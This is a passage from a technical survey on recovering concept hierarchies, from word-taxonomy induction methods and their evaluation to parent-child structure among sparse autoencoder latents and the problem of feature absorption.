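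If tokens replace contexts, and $x_i$ is 1 when a latent fires on token $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the inclusion formula gives activation coverage. Grandien and colleagues call this quantity activation implication and use it as one of their requirements for a hierarchy. The main difference is that two words can share contexts without ever occurring together, whereas two latents overlap only if they fire on the same token, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

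In both cases, a method can rate a word as more general just because it is more frequent. Geffet and Dagan cite an earlier study in which an inclusion measure identified the more general word in 71% of pairs, while always choosing the more frequent word was right in 70%. *More than just Frequency?* (2021) finds that the predictions of three popular measures overlap strongly and closely follow word frequency. A method like this will tend to put "canine" under "dog", because people write "dog" far more often.

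For latents, the connection is exact. The coverage in each direction has the same numerator, the number of tokens on which both latents fire, so

$$\frac{P(\text{parent fires} \mid \text{child fires})}{P(\text{child fires} \mid \text{parent fires})} = \frac{P(\text{parent fires})}{P(\text{child fires})}.$$

Comparing the two coverages always selects the latent that fires more often as the parent. In the running example, the coverages are 1 and 0.2, and the animal latent fires five times as often as the dog latent. Choosing the more frequent latent is correct for a clean is-a pair, but it adds no evidence that the two latents have an is-a relation.

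A latent that fires very often then plays the part of a word like "element". One refinement from work on words, called invCL, also requires the parent to occur in contexts that the child lacks. It multiplies the coverage by one minus the reverse coverage and takes the square root. For latents, this can make things worse. Compare a clean animal latent with an unrelated latent that fires at random on 90% of the 10,000 tokens:

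| Proposed parent of "dog" | Coverage | Reverse coverage | invCL | Coverage divided by firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal latent (1,000 tokens) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 10 |
| Unrelated latent (9,000 tokens) | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 1 |

The unrelated latent scores higher on invCL because it fires on many tokens that aren't about dogs. Dividing the coverage by the parent's overall firing rate corrects this. Roller and colleagues made a similar correction to their pattern counts. Without it, "France is a country" would score higher than "France is a republic" just because "country" is a more common word.

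The corrected score is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which latent is the parent, and a leash latent that fires mostly near dogs would also score well. The correction also wouldn't filter out the meaningless latent that Cao and colleagues found, which fires on about 20% of tokens and still has a corrected score of 5 where its coverage is perfect.

### Classifiers trained on word pairs

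Supervised methods learn from labelled word pairs. A typical one concatenates the vectors of the two words and trains a classifier to decide whether the first is a kind of the second. Shwartz and colleagues found that such classifiers generally do better than unsupervised measures, but that their performance depends on the mix of training pairs.

They were responding to an objection that Levy and colleagues raised in 2015, that these classifiers learn about single words rather than the relation between them. If every training pair that ends in "animal" is a true one, a classifier can succeed by memorising that "animal" is a typical parent and accepting anything paired with it, including "leash".

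A linear classifier can hardly avoid this. It gives the pair $(x, y)$ the score $a \cdot x + b \cdot y + c$, which is one number for the first word plus another for the second. It follows that

$$s(\text{dog}, \text{animal}) + s(\text{rose}, \text{plant}) = s(\text{dog}, \text{plant}) + s(\text{rose}, \text{animal}).$$

If the classifier accepts pairs scoring above zero and accepts both true pairs on the left, it must also accept at least one false pair on the right. Only a classifier that multiplies or otherwise combines the two words' features can check whether they match.

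*Relations such as Hypernymy* (2016) partly answers the objection. It found that nearly all of the important features in such classifiers resembled Hearst patterns, for example occurring before the phrase "such as". The classifiers had therefore learned real signs of is-a relations from the labels alone. But these features combine evidence from a whole collection of text. They show that "animal" often appears as a parent, which isn't evidence that it's the parent of "leash".

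### Hyperbolic embeddings

Another approach gives each term a position in a space that suits trees. Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, placed terms inside a ball of radius 1 with the distance

$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + 2\,\frac{\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert^2)}\right).$$

In the Poincaré ball, distances grow quickly towards the edge, which leaves room for the many terms at the bottom of a tree. If "animal" is at the centre and "dog" and "cat" are each an ordinary distance of 0.9 from it, at right angles, then the Poincaré distance is 2.94 from "animal" to either and 5.20 between "dog" and "cat". The latter is 88% of the route through "animal", compared with 71% in ordinary space. This is closer to a tree, where the only route between siblings runs through their parent. Distance is symmetric,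 so the direction of the is-a relation has to come from position, with general terms near the centre and specific ones near the edge.

Nickel and Kiela trained the embeddings on WordNet's is-a pairs and tested whether those pairs ended up close together. With five dimensions, the mean average precision was 0.82, compared with 0.02 in ordinary space. They reported a large advantage even with 200 dimensions, but a rerun of the experiment did not support this. *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph* (Bansal and Benton, 2021) found hyperbolic and ordinary space about equal at 50 dimensions, with scores of 0.89, and ordinary space slightly better at 100. The original comparison had probably confined the ordinary vectors to a ball of radius 1, a limit that only the hyperbolic vectors need. When Bansal and Benton imposed this limit on the ordinary vectors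 at 50 dimensions, their score fell to 0.11.

Language models' activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so hierarchy alone is no reason to expect them to be hyperbolic. The test also starts from relations that people have already written down. *Inferring Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora via Hyperbolic Embeddings* (2019) starts from Hearst matches instead, and warns that a graph built from loose patterns contains false relations and cycles. Its method gives each term a cone in hyperbolic space that should contain the term's children. *Exploring Semantic Capacity of Terms* (2020) describes this as a way to predict missing relations and correct wrong matches.

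### Asking a language model

Most recent methods get their evidence from language models. Some fine-tune a model on labelled pairs, and others only prompt it. *BoostTaxo* (Ling, Qin and colleagues, 2026) turns Hearst's patterns into questions. For each ordered pair of terms, it asks a small model in five wordings whether a statement such as "a dog is a kind of animal" holds. A hundred terms give 9,900 pairs and 49,500 questions, which is why a small model does the first round. The method also adds candidates whose definitions are similar, and a larger model then ranks and scores the best ones.

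Because a term like "apple" can mean a fruit or a company, they also look up a definition for each term and have a model rewrite the definition to fit the root of the taxonomy.

Other methods have a model write the whole tree. *Controlled Knowledge Engineering for Taxonomy Induction with Tool-Grounded LLM Agents* (Limniatis, Schaarmann and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these with its own system, TIGA. In the first, the model writes the tree in one pass. In the second, Chain-of-Layer, it works down from the root one level at a time. In TIGA, the model edits a stored tree with four tools, logs its actions and reasons, and keeps a list of organising rules it can revise.

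They scored each tree against one made by people. The first number in each cell is the F1 score for all ancestors, and the second is for direct parents only. If a tree puts "spaniel" directly under "animal" and skips "dog", it gets the direct parent wrong but one ancestor right. All the results are for Gemma4-31b, an open model:

| | WordNet | DBLP (computer science) | TExEval-2 (including food) | GProd (products) |
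|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 67 / 55 | 12 / 12 | 30 / 31 | 55 / 37 |
| Chain-of-Layer | 77 / 60 | 78 / 50 | 79 / 58 | 81 / 59 |
| TIGA | 86 / 67 | 76 / 55 | 83 / 65 | 85 / 71 |

The one-pass method did very badly on computer science mainly because it left out links, rather than because the model lacked specialist knowledge. Its trees contained few links, but those were more often right than TIGA's, and the same model scored 78 on ancestors when it worked level by level. TIGA did worse on computer science than on WordNet, which may reflect unfamiliar terms or larger trees. It did at least as well on products as on WordNet, so specialised vocabulary isn't always harder.

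Language models also leave out terms or invent new ones, and they give terms several parents where the task allows one. TIGA's tools and stored tree reduce these errors but require more model calls. On TExEval-2, with another model, TIGA made about 1,008 calls to build 18 small taxonomies, compared with 161 for Chain-of-Layer. A final review by the model improved the direct-parent score on WordNet by about 8 points but slightly lowered it on TExEval-2, where three rounds of revision were often too few for the larger trees.

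Answers about separate links can also contradict one another. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes Macaw, a question-answering model that answered that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but that a sparrow does not have feet. Macaw is old, and current models are unlikely to fail on that question, but small error rates add up along a chain. If each link is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of five links is fully correct only 59% of the time.

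### From scored pairs to a tree or graph

Scores for separate pairs rarely form a valid hierarchy by themselves. Suppose a method has scored possible parents for four terms under the root "animal":

| Child | Parent "animal" | Parent "canine" | Parent "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 0.7 | – | 0.8 |
| Dog | 0.7 | 0.9 | – |
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Spaniel | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If a method gives every term its best parent, "dog" goes under "canine" and "canine" goes under "dog". This cycle cuts "dog", "canine" and "spaniel" off from "animal".

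Ling and colleagues solve this with the Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm, which finds the tree with the highest total score. It starts from the best parents, as above, and then breaks each cycle with the change that lowers the total score least. Moving "canine" under "animal" lowers the score by 0.1 (from 0.8 to 0.7), while moving "dog" there lowers it by 0.2, so the algorithm moves "canine". The result is animal → canine → dog → spaniel, with "cat" directly under "animal".

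To get a graph that allows several parents, one can keep all seven links that score at least 0.5. Removing the weakest link in the cycle, from "dog" to "canine", leaves six. The links from "animal" to "dog" and to "spaniel" are redundant because longer paths already imply them. Removing these two, a step called transitive reduction, leaves the same four links as the tree. Grandien and colleagues likewise define their concept graphs for SAEs as free of cycles and redundant links.

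The clean-up always produces a valid structure, but that structure can still be wrong. If "dog" had scored 0.85 under "animal" instead of 0.7, the best tree would have put "canine" under "dog". Ling and colleagues define a taxonomy as a graph that allows several parents, but their last step always produces a tree, so it drops some true parents.

Nor can clean-up restore a link for which there is no evidence, such as one that full absorption has hidden from activation coverage.

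### Given terms and unnamed latents

The methods in this section make three assumptions that an SAE can't make. One is that somebody supplies the terms. Limniatis and colleagues require each term to appear exactly once in the tree, so they can detect an omission by checking the list. With an SAE, there is no list of the network's concepts, so a missing animal latent is much harder to notice. (Hearst's method does find terms in the text, but they arrive with names.)

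Taxonomy-induction methods also assume that there is evidence about is-a relations in phrases, labels or a language model's knowledge. With an SAE, the only evidence is activations. For words, the best evidence is a phrase that names both concepts and their relation, but latents have no equivalent. Activation coverage corresponds to distributional inclusion, which was the weaker kind of evidence in the tests on BLESS.

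The third assumption is that each word stands for one concept, which fails when a word has several senses. An E-Type is a Jaguar and a jaguar is a cat, so a graph that ignores senses makes a sports car a kind of cat. SAEs can avoid this because the activation at "jaguar" depends on the surrounding sentence, so separate latents can fire for the car and the animal. But latents have no names, so someone has to work out from examples what each one represents. A mistake there can make a correct link look wrong or a wrong one look correct.

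### Answers and activations

A taxonomy that a language model writes shows how the model answers prompts, but not whether the model's activations for "dog" contain an "animal" direction in ordinary text, or whether an SAE has an "animal" latent. For example, Sakata and colleagues' linear method misplaced dolphins even though the model had classified them correctly in a quiz.

Answers also depend on the prompt. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) fine-tuned two families of language models on text about an artificial taxonomy of invented words. Members of the same category moved closer together in activation space, and clustering the activations recovered the whole tree. But a prompt that implied a different taxonomy could override the learned one, so a model's answers may not match the taxonomy stored in its weights. The clustering result is encouraging for activation-based methods, but a cluster of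 dogs and cats is not the same as a separate direction for "animal".

Probes give more direct evidence, and their results suggest that activations encode is-a relations less evenly than a finished taxonomy implies. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes Lin and Ng's 2022 study of BERT, an early language model. When a probe detected both links in a chain, such as spaniel to dog and dog to animal, it also detected the implied link from spaniel to animal about 80% of the time. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tested probes on the same word pairs in both orders. The probes lost little accuracy on one direction of the relation and clearly more on the other, although both orders express the same fact.

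## How can one tell whether a recovered hierarchy is right?

No single score can show that a recovered hierarchy is right, because a wrong one can do well on any one of the usual measures. Topic-model scores mostly ignore the links between topics, and taxonomy scores check links against reference works that have gaps and errors. For SAEs, activation coverage can rank an unrelated latent above the true parent. Grandien and colleagues therefore tested six SAE designs against seven requirements. They found mostly shallow hierarchies, in which parents often fire more weakly as their children fire more strongly.

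### Prediction and coherence in topic models

One way to test a topic model is to fit it to some documents and calculate the probability it gives to others. This held-out likelihood usually appears as perplexity, where lower is better:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i)\Big)$$

Here $w_1,\dots,w_N$ are the words of the held-out documents. A model that gives each of them a probability of 1/500 has a perplexity of 500.

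A topic model can predict text well and still produce topics that people can't understand. In 2009, Chang and colleagues tested this with two tasks for human readers. The first was word intrusion, the odd-one-out test described earlier. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) explains that the intruder is improbable in the topic being tested but probable in another, so "engine" should stand out among "dog", "cat", "horse", "sheep" and "goat". In the second task, topic intrusion, the reader sees a document with four topics and has to pick the one that doesn't belong. Perplexity correlated only weakly with the human results, according to *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017).

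Human tests are expensive, so most researchers use automatic coherence scores, which typically measure how much more often a topic's words occur together than chance would predict. These scores do better than perplexity. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) says that several studies have found that coherence scores correlate with human judgement, but it still runs a human intrusion test because its documents come from a specialist field. It adds a human test of whether topics are distinct, which automatic scores usually measure by how much the topics' words overlap.

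Language models can also judge topics. *Contextualized Topic Coherence Metrics* (2023) asks a chatbot to name a topic in one word and list any words that don't fit. The score is the share of words that fit, averaged over topics. Girrbach and Akata likewise used a language model, Phi-4, as the judge in the comparison described earlier. They also measured diversity, because a model could get a high coherence score by repeating a few narrow topics. But diverse topics can still be incoherent. With 500 topics on the text collections, TSCTM produced the most diverse topics, but the judge found the intruder in only 22% of its tests, when guessing would give 17%.

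Word-based scores such as coherence, diversity and word intrusion don't measure whether topics are in the right place in the tree. Moving the dog topic from "animals" to "vehicles" wouldn't change any topic's words, so these scores would stay the same. Held-out likelihood would probably get worse, but it is one number for the whole collection, so it can't show which link is wrong.

### Comparing a taxonomy with a standard

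Taxonomy induction can be tested more directly, by comparing the recovered links with a human-made taxonomy. *SemEval-2016 Task 13* (Bordea, Lefever and Buitelaar, 2016) describes TExEval-2, a competition in which five teams arranged lists of terms about food, science and the environment into taxonomies. The taxonomies used as the standard came from WordNet, the EU's Eurovoc thesaurus, and a combination of Wikipedia and specialist taxonomies. Edge precision is the share of a system's links that appear in the standard, edge recall is the share of the standard's links that the system found, and the F-score combines the two.

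The organisers also entered a simple string rule, which makes one term a kind of another if it starts or ends with the other. This correctly puts "network science" under "science", but it would also make a hot dog a kind of dog. These are the average English results for the rule and three of the systems:

| | String rule | TAXI | USAAR | QASSIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-score | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
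| Similarity of structure | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Correct links among those missing from the standard | not tested | 20% | 49% | 10% |

The string rule had the best F-score, although it uses only spelling. Its taxonomies were split into an average of 37 separate parts and shared almost no structure with the standards.

The measure in the second row cuts both trees at each level and compares the resulting groups of terms. Suppose that at one level the standard tree has the groups {dog, cat, horse} and {car, bus}, while a system's tree has {dog, cat} and {horse, car, bus}. Each tree has four pairs of terms that share a group, and two of these pairs (dog with cat, and car with bus) appear in both. The score at that level is $2/\sqrt{4 \times 4} = 0.5$. QASSIT did best on this measure despite a low F-score, so the two measures can favour different systems.

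The last row shows how much a standard can leave out. For each system and domain, an annotator checked up to 100 new links, meaning links absent from the standard, and accepted only those that were correct, relevant and not too general. The annotator accepted "linguine is a pasta" but rejected "lemon is a food" because "fruit" would be more precise. USAAR, which relies on names that contain their parent, such as "apple pie", did especially well on food terms from WordNet, where 81% of its sampled new links were accepted.

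An incomplete standard can make a system look much less precise than it is, by an amount that varies between systems. USAAR proposed 540 links for that list. Based on its F-score, about 381 of them were in the standard, which gives a precision of 71%. If 81% of the remaining links were also right, the true precision was about 94%. The same calculation for TAXI, which uses Hearst-like patterns, raises its precision from 26% to about 50%.

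SemEval, the workshop series that ran the competition, had warned of this in its plan for the 2015 edition, predicting that WordNet would have low recall because it covers most technical fields only partly. Standards also contain errors. While translating the English taxonomies, Bordea and colleagues found "conserve" wrongly listed as a kind of "confiture", and the Italian version of the WordNet food taxonomy ended up with cycles.

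The score also depends on whether a test counts direct parents or all ancestors. Suppose the reference hierarchy has "animal" and "vehicle" under one root, "dog" under "animal", and 100 breeds under "dog". If a system moves "dog" to "vehicle", it gets only 1 of 103 direct links wrong. But "dog" and all the breeds lose "animal" as an ancestor, so 101 of the 304 ancestor relations are missing. Recall is 99% for direct parents and 67% for ancestors. Anyone using the tree to find animals would care about ancestor recall.

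### Scoring a taxonomy without a standard

For most new taxonomies there is no standard to compare with. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies*, propose two scores for this case. The first checks whether terms with similar meanings are close together in the tree. It measures similarity of meaning with an embedding model, and closeness in the tree with

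$$W(a,b) = \frac{2 \times \text{depth of the lowest shared ancestor}}{\text{depth of } a + \text{depth of } b},$$

where the root has depth 1. If "dog" and "cat" are under "animal", "car" is under "vehicle", and both categories are under the root, then $W$ is 0.67 for dog and cat but 0.33 for dog and car. The score is the rank correlation between the two kinds of similarity over all pairs of terms.

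The second score evaluates the links between terms. It uses a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Given a description of the child term, the model outputs the probability that the description implies a sentence such as "A dog is a type of animal". The method takes the geometric mean of these probabilities along the path from the root to each term, then averages over all terms. A bad link near the root therefore lowers the score for every term beneath it.

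Wullschleger and colleagues tested the scores by moving between 2% and 32% of the terms in five good taxonomies to random new parents. As more terms were moved, both scores fell in line with the F-score against the original. An older measure, which uses only groups of terms at the bottom of the tree, didn't change when whole branches moved. A version of the second score that only requires the child's description not to contradict the link was also less useful. In a small example, it gave 0.99 to the correct tree and 0.94 to the worst of 10,000 random arrangements.

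Random damage is easier to detect than the mistakes real systems make, which often put a term under a similar but wrong parent. When Wullschleger and colleagues moved terms only to nearby parents, the first score followed the F-score less closely, while the second still followed it well. However, the test of the language model behind the second score used random, unrelated pairs as false links, so it gives little evidence of whether the model would reject "leash" under "dog". That placement would probably raise the first score, because the words are related.

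*FoodTaxo* (2025) uses both scores and also compares its taxonomies with a standard. The language models that check the taxonomies are unrelated to those that build them. If the same model did both, its mistakes could pass the check.

### Coverage, absorption scores and judges

The same problem arises for SAEs when researchers choose parents by activation coverage and then report high coverage as evidence. This method can also pick the wrong parent. Suppose the dog latent fires on exactly the 200 dog tokens, and the animal latent misses 150 of them but fires on every other animal token. An unrelated latent fires on 2,000 of the 10,000 tokens, including all 200 dog tokens, with the other 1,800 spread evenly over the rest of the text. The unrelated latent would be picked as the parent because it covers all the dog tokens, while the animal latent covers only 50.

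| | Animal latent | Unrelated latent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which it fires | 850 | 2,000 |
| Recall on animal tokens | 85% | 35% |
| Precision on animal tokens | 100% | 17% |
| Coverage of the dog latent | 25% | 100% |
| Coverage divided by firing rate | 2.9 | 5.0 |

The animal latent is the better detector of animals, but a rule based on coverage would choose the unrelated latent as the parent of "dog". Correcting for how often each latent fires doesn't help, because absorption keeps the animal latent from firing on so many dog examples. Cao and colleagues' reconstruction condition could reject the unrelated latent if its decoder vector has little in common with the dog direction.

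Overall recall has the opposite weakness. It is as high as 85% even though the animal latent misses three quarters of the dogs. An absorption rate over all animal tokens also understates the problem. If the dog latent has absorbed the animal direction on all 150 missed tokens, the rate is only 15%. For a rare animal with ten tokens, complete absorption would add just one percentage point.

Coverage also depends on the cut-off for firing. An animal latent that has an activation of 0.1 on every dog token has a coverage of 1 if any positive activation counts as firing, and 0 if the cut-off is 0.2.

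Language-model judges assess meaning, but mostly from texts on which the latents fire strongly. A judge shown texts about cats and horses for one latent and dogs for the other would correctly label them "animal" and "dog", but those texts wouldn't show that the animal latent misses most dogs. Luo and colleagues also didn't test their judge on pairs known to be wrong, so we don't know how often it accepts them.

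### Seven requirements for an SAE hierarchy

Grandien and colleagues argue that a hierarchy has to satisfy several conditions at once. They derived seven requirements from older research on taxonomies and from recent work on SAEs, and gave each a measure that needs no human labels:

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Interpretability: each latent represents an understandable concept | How similar the images that activate the latent are to one another |
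| Hierarchical abstractness: children are more specific than their parent | Share of links in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity: children of one parent belong together | Average similarity between the children's typical images |
| Activation implication: the parent fires when the child does | Activation coverage |
| Activation dominance: the parent fires at least as strongly as the child | Share of inputs on which this holds, when both fire |
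| Frequent refinement: the parent often fires with one of its children | Share of the parent's firings with at least one active child |
| Conditional correlation: parent and child strengths rise together | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child, when any child fires |

The last four concern firing, and they aren't all supposed to reach 1. In the running example, a perfect animal latent with children for dogs and cats would have a refinement frequency of 0.5, because half of the animal tokens are about other animals. A child can also reasonably fire more strongly than its parent on some inputs. For example, an image may clearly show an egg without showing whether a chicken laid it.

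Activation dominance and conditional correlation are the most useful additions, because they can detect soft absorption. In the two-latent model at $\delta = 0.5$, coverage is perfect, but the animal latent fires less than half as strongly as the dog latent on a dog token, so the pair fails the dominance test.

### Building and comparing the graphs

Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of SAE: an ordinary TopK SAE, both Matryoshka designs, Li and Ren's design with different penalties for different groups, a matching-pursuit SAE and an H-SAE. They used activations from three models that process images: CLIP, DINOv2 and the small multimodal model Gemma-4 E2B. Each activation represented a whole image for CLIP and DINOv2, and an image patch for Gemma. They trained each design three times, and every SAE had about 6,100 latents, with 64 active at a time.

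An H-SAE has its own tree. For the other designs, Grandien and colleagues built a graph from a form of coverage that gives more weight to inputs on which the child fires strongly. With CLIP and DINOv2, they used 500,000 images to build the graphs and another 500,000 to evaluate them. The steps were:

1. Discard latents that fire on fewer than 20 of the images.
2. Link a parent to a child if the weighted coverage is at least 0.9.
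3. Remove top-level latents with fewer than five descendants, along with descendants that have no other place in the graph.
4. Remove latents whose children make up at least 5% of the whole dictionary, since these often fire on nearly everything.
5. Remove links that a longer path already implies.

The resulting graphs for CLIP differed greatly in size and depth:

| SAE | Latents in the graph | Parents | Latents on the third level or below |
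|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| Li and Ren's grouped penalties | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries (Bussmann and colleagues) | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity (Zaigrajew and colleagues) | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies therefore have only two levels. An animal latent might have a dog latent below it, but the dog latent would rarely have a spaniel latent below it. The matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed CLIP's activations best, leaving 6% of the variance unexplained compared with 11% for the TopK SAE. But its similar latents fired together so rarely that its graph was empty.

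### What the measures found

Even in the ordinary TopK SAE, children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings belonged together. The firing was less consistent, as parents seldom had an active child and the activation strengths of parents and children had little relation to each other. Li and Ren's design was no better, and often slightly worse.

Both Matryoshka designs did better overall on firing, but soft absorption remained. With nested dictionaries, children were about equally likely to be more or less specific than their parents. Nested sparsity gave clearer and deeper families, with parents that fired more often alongside their children. This was surprising because there was reason to expect nested sparsity to encourage absorption. But the measures cover only links that passed the coverage test, so absorption could still have removed others.

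The depth of that hierarchy is also less impressive than it looks, because many siblings are near duplicates. For about 1,700 of its latents, the latent and its closest sibling fired together on more than half of the images on which either fired. Sibling similarity can't detect this duplication, since identical latents get the highest possible score. Specificity changed clearly between the first and second levels, but deeper levels were about as specific as the second.

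In the H-SAE, parents and children fired together consistently, as its design requires, but by the image-similarity measure the children were nearly always less specific than their parents, mainly because many of them represented no clear concept. One parent fired on kitchens and living rooms, while the images that most strongly activated one of its children had nothing obvious in common. This contrasts with the question-word example that Muchane and colleagues found in text. The H-SAE's size may be part of the reason. To match the other SAEs' total number of latents, it had only 361 top-level latents, of which 32 were active on each image. A typical parent was therefore very broad, firing on about 9% of all images.

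Soft absorption appeared in every design that produced a graph for CLIP or DINOv2. The average correlation between parent and child strengths was positive, but each graph had many families in which the parent fired more weakly as its children fired more strongly. The main trends were the same for all three image models. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes mostly from how SAEs are trained, as long as the activations contain enough information. They suggest that a less sparse SAE that fires consistently could be more useful than a sparser one that fires inconsistently.

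### How far to trust these results

The study covers only images, so it doesn't show how the designs compare on language models. It also leaves out the HSAE and the Tree SAE, two of the three designs that build parent-child links into training.

A bigger problem is that all the graphs except the H-SAE's come from firing patterns alone. The 0.9 threshold nearly guarantees a high score for activation implication, so that score is little help in judging which SAE is best. The threshold also makes the worst absorption hard to detect. With a coverage of 25%, the link from "animal" to "dog" would never enter the graph, while the link from the unrelated latent would. The pruning steps might remove that latent, but only if it had very many children or very few descendants. Different thresholds changed the size of the graphs but had little effect on how the designs compared, though every threshold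 has this bias.

Grandien and colleagues checked the label-free measures on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with a known hierarchy of classes. Children should be more specific than their parents, and they were in 94% of the links. A correct hierarchy therefore scores well, but a wrong one could too. Suppose photographs of dogs have an average similarity of 0.8 to one another, as do photographs of trucks, while a dog and a truck have a similarity of 0.2. A meaningless category made up equally of dogs and trucks has an average similarity of 0.5, so both of its children count as more specific, and the mistake would have to be detected from sibling similarity.

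The size and depth of the graphs were stable across training runs, but as with topic models, this doesn't show that the same latents were linked each time. Grandien and colleagues recommend human inspection alongside the measures. One of their graphs has a concept labelled "asheville" that fires mostly on birds against the sky and has moons and plants among its children.

### A minimum set of tests

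Each field has something that the others lack, and a convincing test of an SAE hierarchy would combine them. It should start with labelled examples and report recall separately for each child, since the average hides the worst cases. For the two latents above, the results would be:

| | Dogs | Cats | Other animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal latent | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated latent | 100% | 18% | 18% |

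This shows that the animal latent has a gap at "dog" and that the other latent isn't a parent of all three groups. Precision should accompany these figures, because a latent that fires on every token has perfect recall for every child.

Testing a recovered hierarchy requires false links for comparison. One can swap children between parents, as in HiPACE's control with WordNet families, and see whether the scores fall. Human or language-model judges could do a version of the word intrusion test, in which they see examples from five children of one parent and one child of another and pick out the intruder. A second round should use related intruders, such as a leash latent among latents for kinds of dog, because random ones only test whether the children share a theme. When judging single links, judges should also have to say which concept is broader.

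Evaluators should then compare the recovered links with a taxonomy that wasn't used to build them. WordNet would work for everyday nouns, with separate scores for direct parents and all ancestors. Evaluators should also check by hand a sample of the recovered links that WordNet lacks, as Bordea and colleagues did, and report how many latents match no WordNet concept. Otherwise, an SAE could score well on a few easy animal concepts while most of its graph went untested.

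Repeated training runs show whether the hierarchy depends on the random starting point. Checking the links requires matching latents between runs, for instance by their decoder vectors, and counting how many links reappear. If each latent independently has an 80% chance of a match in the other run, both ends of a link will have matches only 64% of the time.

Finally, interventions can show whether the language model uses the parent and child directions as the hierarchy implies. In Park and colleagues' geometry, with the example vectors used earlier, switching off a latent that fires at 1 on a dog token changes the scores of the possible next words like this:

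| Latent switched off | "dog" | "cat" | "horse" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, $(1,0,0)$ | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dog, refinement only, $(0,1,0)$ | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Dog, with "animal" absorbed, $(1,1,0)$ | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing a clean dog latent makes other animals more likely, because the animal latent is still active. This doesn't happen if the dog latent has absorbed "animal". In a real model, later layers would change the numbers, so researchers should compare the effects with those of random directions of the same size. They should also test examples of every child concept, because switching off the animal latent would change nothing on the 150 dog tokens it misses, and an average over all animals could hide that.
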